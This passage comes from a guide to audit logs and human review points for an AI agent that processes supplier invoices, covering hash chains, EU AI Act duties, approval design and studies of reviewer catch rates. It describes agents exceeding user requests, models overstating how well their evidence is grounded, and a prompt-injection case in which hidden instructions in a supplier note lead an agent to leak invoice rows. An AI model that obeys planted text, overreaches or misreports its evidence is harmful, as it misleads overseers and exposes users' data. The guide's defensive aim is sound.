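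Finally, anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the chain. The forger in the example only needs to calculate and save 000 and 800. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops forgers who don't have the key, but the person who holds it can still rewrite everything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that an audit log the operator controls still requires trust in the operator.

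The company can reduce this problem by sending the latest hash and the number of entries to its outside accountant every evening. If someone later rewrites the three entries, the chain will no longer produce 600, the hash the accountant received. Entries written since the last message remain unprotected, and the accountant's copy can't show whether the original entries were true.

### ESAA's two projects

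ESAA, the architecture for programming agents, instead uses a hash to check whether its event log and project overview still agree. The check recalculates the list of tasks from the log, converts the list to a standard form, calculates one SHA-256 hash, and compares it with the hash stored in the overview.

This catches someone who edits the log to change a task's status but leaves the stored hash alone. Someone who can write to both files can avoid being caught by rebuilding the overview and storing a new hash. Changing the time of an event or the name of the agent in the log could also go undetected, because the task fields that ESAA requires in the overview include neither, so the hash might stay the same.

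Dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects. The smaller, a single web page, had 9 tasks and 49 events. The larger, a clinic dashboard, had 50 tasks, 31 of them finished at the time of the analysis. Both projects passed the hash check, and ESAA's orchestrator rejected no agent output in either.

The dashboard's log was less detailed. Dos Santos Filho reduced the types of event from 15 to 5 and dropped the entries for assigning work to an agent and for writing files, reasoning that they can be inferred from the remaining events. The remaining events are enough to show which tasks are finished, but an auditor who infers a file change is assuming that it took place. The log also contains 30 completions, one fewer than the number of finished tasks in the analysis. One task may have been finished before the log began, but the totals alone can't confirm this.

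Two projects are enough to show that the design can work, and dos Santos Filho claims only technical feasibility and verifiable state, not better performance. But the projects provide little evidence of how well the check detects false records, because nobody tampered with either log. They also didn't test how the system handles bad output, because no output was rejected.

### The price of requiring evidence

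Xu's fault-injection study tested whether a runtime could detect tampering with its saved evidence. The full runtime, which protects that evidence with a keyed hash chain, detected all 89 alterations that Xu could confirm, while a version without the chain detected none. The full runtime correctly located 67 of the 89 alterations, and the result for the other 22 was unknown. In another 11 pairs of trials, the alteration either wasn't triggered or its outcome was unknown.

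The 1,000 clean trials produced no false alarms, but they repeated only six cases. Xu also controlled the key, so the results don't apply to an attacker who has the key.

The same runtime marks an action as finished only after saving the evidence. It completed 41.94 operations per second on Linux and 3.00 on Windows, about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version (318.81 and 20.57), which keeps no lasting record and doesn't block unauthorized actions. Xu didn't time the runtime's parts separately, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from saving the evidence. The difference is trivial for the company, because 50 payments take about 17 seconds even at three operations per second.

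The loss of availability matters more. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The runtime saves this evidence after it sends the action, so leaving the task unresolved doesn't prevent the action. Invoice 17 would stay open even though the bank had paid it.

The company should accept that delay for payments, because otherwise it would close invoices without evidence that anyone can check later. The harness should alert a person to the delay. A full disk does less harm if it also blocks the earlier "payment started" entry, because then no money moves. The harness can safely repeat reading a scan, so a missing evidence file for that step doesn't justify stopping the workflow.

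### Personal data and secrets

If the supplier of invoice 17 is self-employed, the log that helps an auditor also contains a person's name, address and bank account. Data protection law may eventually require the company to erase this information, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that avoids this conflict. The system encrypts each entry's content and computes the chain from a hash of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can still see that a decision was made and what its outcome was.

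Someone with a list of likely bank accounts could still hash each one and look for a match with the remaining hash. To prevent this, the harness can include a random value in each content hash and delete that value along with the content.

Erasing content also removes evidence, so the company should set a retention period for each type of data. Accounting rules may require it to keep the amount and the approval for years, while it may have no reason to keep a supplier's phone number that long.

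The harness should remove passwords and access keys before writing a log entry. If it saves the exact text of every request, it may also save the key that authorizes bank transfers, and then anyone who can read the log can use that key. If a key still reaches the log, the company should cancel it, because backups may already contain copies.

### False or hostile text

A record can also carry someone else's false statement into later steps. Suppose the scan of invoice 17 includes the line "new account confirmed by phone, no further check needed". The model copies the line into the match record in step 2. In step 3, a new session reads that record and treats the line as the workflow's own finding, because nothing shows that the supplier wrote it. If the harness also saves the line in the supplier notes, it may affect payments for months. A hash chain would protect the false line from alteration,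 just as it would any other text.

ESAA limits what a misled agent can do. Agents can't write to the log or the project files, and ordinary software checks the format and permissions of everything they propose. But a proposal with the wrong account number can still pass the format check.

The harness should therefore record who wrote each passage when it saves it, because the model can't be relied on to work this out later. When Dai and colleagues asked three models to label their own evidence, the models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of it rested on something other than the agent's own words. Once authorship is recorded, the harness can accept "account confirmed" only from the employee who made the phone call.

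If the company discovers a false entry, it should add a correction and leave the original in the log for the auditor. The harness then has to use the correction in later inputs and repeat any step that relied on the false entry.

### What EU law and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A workflow that screens job applicants would probably be classified as high-risk, but a similar workflow that pays suppliers probably would not.

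The European Commission's *Article 12*, the law's main logging rule, says that a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it enters the market, and monitor its operation.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law says otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

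These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

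Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't specify individual fields, and it doesn't require protection against tampering or a second record from outside the harness. Zhao also notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short, since an annual audit may examine payments that are almost a year old.

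Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao reports that in September 2026 ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao hadn't been able to read either draft, so it isn't clear from this account whether they require an independent record.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, goes further than Article 12 in requiring tamper-evident audit records for agents. Its seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry for invoice 17 could therefore fill that field with "bank transfer requested" and omit both the account and the 4,800 euros. The company needs those details in its log to compare the payment with the bank's statement. The draft may still change and creates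 no legal duty.

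## Where a person can review the work

A review point is a place where the workflow stops until a person approves, edits or rejects an artifact or action. For example, a review before a bank makes a payment can prevent an error that an audit might not uncover until months later. A review point is useful only if the harness has saved the artifact, the next action hasn't begun, and the reviewer can still change the outcome.

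If the harness hasn't saved the proposal for invoice 17, a restart may produce a different proposal from the one the manager read. If the harness sends the transfer while the manager is still reading, the decision comes too late. If the workflow pays after a day without an answer, a manager on holiday can't stop the payment.

| Step | What a reviewer can look at | What the reviewer can still change |
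|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | The extracted data beside the scan | A misread amount or account number |
| 2. Match it to an order | The invoice, order and delivery note | The choice of order, or the answer to an open question |
| 3. Propose a payment | Payee, account, amount and date | Any of these, or whether to pay at all |
| 4. Obtain approval | The recorded decision | A second person can object, or the manager can withdraw the approval |
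| 5. Pay | The exact request to the bank | Everything before the harness sends it, but afterwards the company can only ask for the money back |
| 6. Notify the supplier | A draft of the email | The text and the recipient, until the harness sends it |

The company could have a person review every step, but 50 invoices would then need 300 reviews. If a person reviews each invoice only once, the best place is just after step 3, because the proposal draws on the earlier steps and no money has moved. The workflow currently saves the email only when sending it, so reviewing the email would need a small change to make the harness save a draft first.

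### What the reviewer needs to see

A proposed action can look correct even though something went wrong several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

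The researchers tested how much of that history reviewers need. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and divided them among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
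| Also the user's original rule and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated in a short summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The summary's contribution is less certain. After adjustment, people who saw it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on linking several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whichever screen they saw. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

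The quality of a summary depends on the program that produces it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would not have seen about one in nine of them. The monitor uses recorded tool calls rather than the agent's description of them, and it reports when evidence is missing.

For invoice 17, the manager's screen should therefore quote the standing rule about changed bank accounts and show the payee, account and amount that the harness will send. If the account is new, the screen should also include a sentence such as "This account comes from an email the supplier sent on Tuesday and differs from the one used for the last payment", with a link to the email.

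### Different ways to involve a person

Reviewers can do more than approve or refuse a single action.

| Kind of review | Example | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | "Pay every invoice that matches its order" | Stopping a wrong approach before any work | The wrong account on one invoice |
| Approving one action | "Transfer 4,800 euros to this account" | Effects that are hard to undo | Errors in earlier steps, if the screen leaves them out |
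| Editing an artifact | Correcting the payment date in the proposal | Small errors that don't justify starting again | New errors made by the editor |
| Answering a question | "Pay after 14 days or 30?" | Facts that only a person knows | Errors the model has no doubts about |
| Reviewing exceptions | Only invoices with a changed account | Saving the reviewer's attention | Cases that the selection rule overlooks |
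| Reviewing afterwards | Checking a sample of last week's payments | Reversible work, and finding repeated errors | The chance to prevent the first error |

People seem to scrutinize plans more than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Part of the gap probably exists because most individual commands are harmless, while a plan leaves more room for disagreement.

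*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm work at points during a task instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that confirming work during the task helped them catch more errors.

When the manager edits a proposal, the harness should save the result as a new version and repeat the acceptance test, since a person can also mistype an account number. A rejection also needs some detail. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. Otherwise, when a manager rejects a payment date, the workflow might drop the invoice or propose the same date for the next one.

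A model asks for clarification only if it notices that it needs help, so it won't ask about an account number it has confidently misread. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments.

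If a person reviews only exceptions, the review depends on the rule that selects them. In the OpenHands toolkit that Wang and colleagues describe, one component rates each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and another decides whether to wait for the user. The built-in risk rater uses a language model. For payments, the company can use firmer criteria in ordinary code, such as whether the account is new or the amount is above a limit.

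In Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype for agents that use websites, the user can edit the plan before the agent starts, interrupt or take over while it works, and approve or refuse sensitive actions.

### Stopping for two days and continuing

A manager may take two days to answer, and the harness shouldn't have to keep a program running for that long. It can suspend the run instead:

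1. The harness saves the state, the proposal and the question for the manager.
2. The process ends, which frees the computer for other work.
3. The manager decides, and a separate program records the decision, the person, the time and the version of the proposal.
4. A new process loads the state, reads the decision and continues.

The frameworks handle this pause differently. In AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, the pause ends one run and a new run carries the person's answers, according to its *Interrupts* documentation. Agno, another agent framework, lets a developer store each approval as its own database record, which a client resolves before it continues the run. A separate record suits the invoice workflow because the company can prevent the harness from writing to it.

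In LangGraph, a developer pauses a workflow by calling a function named `interrupt()`. Suppose a node emails the manager and then waits:

```
function ask_manager(state):
    send_email(manager, state.proposal)
    decision = interrupt(state.proposal)
    return decision
```

LangChain explains that `interrupt()` pauses by raising an exception, an error signal that ends the function and passes up to the runtime. The runtime saves the workflow's state and, once the manager answers, restarts the node from its first line, as it does after a crash. `interrupt()` then returns the recorded decision instead of pausing. The node sends the email before it calls `interrupt()`, so the restart sends the manager a second copy.

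A second email is merely annoying, but a bank transfer in the same place would send the money twice. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or making them safe to repeat. Setu, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, complains that splitting a node in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The split is still worth making for payments, because it takes only a few lines of code.

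A node that asks several questions carries another risk, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node asks "Is the new account correct?" and then "Pay now?". If the manager says yes to the first question and the code skips that question when the node restarts, LangGraph uses that yes as the answer to "Pay now?". A developer can avoid this by asking each question in its own node or keeping the order fixed.

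The OpenAI Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the SDK checks whether a tool call needs approval just before the tool runs. If the call needs approval and there is no decision yet, the SDK doesn't start the tool. It returns a list of pending calls and a state that the developer's program can save as text. After the decision, the SDK continues from the point where it paused, and because the tool hadn't started, none of its code has to be rerun.

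The program around the SDK can still repeat work. If the manager decides on three of five pending payments, the run continues with those three and then pauses again for the other two. A program that emails the manager about every pending payment will send the emails about those two again unless it records which emails it has sent.

The company may also change its software during a long wait. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the SDK installed for runs that began on it.

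### What one approval covers

A usable approval identifies the exact version of the artifact and the exact action, expires after a set time, and works only once. "Invoice 17 approved" is too vague to authorize a payment because it doesn't specify what the manager saw.

| Part of the approval | Entry for invoice 17 |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Payment proposal, version 1 |
| Action | Transfer 4,800 euros to the supplier's account ending in 4471 |
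| Expiry | Friday at 17:00 |
| Use | One payment, "invoice-17-payment-1" |

Suppose the manager approves this proposal on Monday. On Tuesday, someone emails the company to say that the supplier has a new bank account ending in 9026, and an employee updates the supplier database. When the harness is ready to pay on Wednesday, the result depends on what it checks.

| What the harness does on Wednesday | If a fraudster sent the email | If the supplier sent it |
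|---|---|---|
| Takes the account from the database and checks only that someone approved invoice 17 | Pays the fraudster | Pays the right account, though nobody approved it |
| Pays the account in the approval without looking at the database | Pays the supplier | Pays the old account, which the supplier may have closed |
| Compares the two and stops if they differ | Asks the manager | Asks the manager |

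Only the last method is safe in both cases. The harness compares the transfer request with the approval to make sure that it sends what the manager approved. It also rereads the supplier database to check whether the facts behind the approval have changed. LangChain similarly advises developers to reread outside information, such as prices, after a long pause and before acting on it.

When the accounts differ, the harness creates version 2 of the proposal and requests a new approval. It shouldn't attach the old approval to the new account. The manager then phones the supplier on a number the company already had, since the email might contain the fraudster's number.

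The expiry limits how long the company relies on an old judgment. The harness should check the expiry immediately before sending the transfer, because a run can resume on time and then wait in a queue. An expired approval should block new payments but should not stop the harness from reconciling a payment it has already sent.

Single-use approvals prevent one decision from authorizing several payments. The OpenAI SDK has an option to keep approving the same tool for the rest of the run, and OpenAI notes that the saved state preserves this choice. If the manager chose that option for invoice 17 in a run that handled all 50 invoices in order, the SDK wouldn't request approval for the remaining 33. A retry with the same idempotency key counts as the same payment, so it needs no second approval. A used approval must stay used after the harness restores a checkpoint.

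### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposal is wrong, $d$ the probability that the reviewer detects the error, $L$ the loss if the wrong payment goes through, and $c$ the cost of the review. The review saves money on average when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose the proposal for invoice 17 has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would cost the full 4,800 euros, and the manager's time costs 5 euros. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents an average loss of

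$$0.02 \times 0.60 \times 4{,}800 = 57.60 \text{ euros}$$

This is well above the cost of the review. A reviewer with a catch rate of only 5% prevents an average loss of 4.80 euros, which is less than the review costs. The break-even catch rate for this invoice is about 5.2%.

The test leaves out mistaken refusals. With the consequence summary, reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, or about 14%. If each mistaken refusal cost the company 20 euros in delays and phone calls, reviewing invoice 17 would cost about 2.80 euros more on average. That barely matters beside 57.60 euros but could determine whether a small invoice is worth reviewing.

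The loss may also be smaller than 4,800 euros, because the company can sometimes recover a wrong payment. The largest uncertainty is usually $d$, which few companies measure.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 60% in the example is close to a measured value. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

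Anthropic obtained a much lower figure in a coding study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers weren't told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

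The next table applies these catch rates to the cost test. Its last column assumes a 2% error rate, a 5-euro review and the loss of the whole amount.

| Reviewers | Bad requests they saw | Errors caught | Smallest invoice worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 556 euros |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 330 euros |
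| Yan, decision on every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 419 euros |
| Anthropic, early in a session | One per session | About 17% | 1,471 euros |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% | 5,000 euros |

The studies differ in their participants, tasks and screens, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. But reviewers did much better when a third or more of the requests were bad than when only one was bad in a long session. At a 2% error rate, the company's manager would see about one wrong proposal in a batch of 50. That is closer to Anthropic's study, so a catch rate of 60% is probably too optimistic for a manager who approves invoices one after another.

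Anthropic's figure may be too pessimistic in other respects. The testers weren't working on their own code, so mistakes had no consequences for them. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. And Anthropic published the study to support replacing most prompts in its own product with an automated check called auto mode.

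Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the same rates applied to invoice 17, a manager's review after the automated check would prevent about 55 cents of loss on average. This is a strong argument against having people repeat what software already checks, but it doesn't apply where the person has other evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

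Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is the better option. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He doubts that any automated check could stop a harmful software package that looks like an ordinary part of running the tests.

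People can also rely too much on a control they helped to set up. In Yan's study, one group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The approval rate was 40.3% for people who decided on every action and 46.1% for a third group, in which a model allowed some actions itself and asked about the rest.

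Yan can't explain this result. The group's members may have felt protected by their rules, but the rules also determined which actions they saw, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a manager's confidence in the process is poor evidence that it works. The result also suggests the company should prefer rules that settle a case, such as the manager's ban on paying changed accounts before a phone call, to rules that only produce another prompt.

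Better review interfaces may also create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues on an interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster but made them more confident when they were wrong.

### Fewer reviews or compulsory ones

The argument for fewer reviews is that a reviewer's attention is limited. If the company asked the manager to approve all six steps, the manager would reach the 50th prompt during the ninth invoice, with 41 invoices left. Reviewing harmless steps, such as reading a scan, would use up the attention needed for the payments.

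Experienced users already behave as if they accept this argument. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

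The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because they don't show whether the interruptions prevented harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Watching and interrupting also works better for software than for payments, because the manager can't interrupt a bank transfer that takes a second. Claude judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers appeared irreversible, but payments and emails make up 100 of the 300 steps in the invoice workflow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

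One argument for compulsory reviews is that the cost test counts the company's losses but not other people's. A wrong decision in a workflow that screens job applicants may do the employer little harm but deprive an applicant of a career. The test also needs an estimate of $p$, and that estimate can suddenly become wrong. A company that dropped its reviews because only 2% of proposals were wrong would be unprotected if a fraudster began sending it convincing invoices.

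Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the logging duties, these rules don't apply yet and probably wouldn't cover the invoice workflow.

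Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, but for remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some exceptions apply in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. A compulsory review by someone who approves everything would hardly be effective oversight. For invoices, the company could require a review whenever an account has changed, an automated check has failed or the amount is above a limit. The manager could then check a random sample of the rest. Reviewing in small batches would keep the manager from reaching a 50th prompt in one sitting.

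The company can set the limit by measuring how many errors the manager catches. It could mix 20 proposals with known errors into several weeks of ordinary work and block those payments even if the manager approves them. If the manager caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. Under the earlier assumptions, even a 36% catch rate would justify reviewing every invoice above roughly 700 euros.
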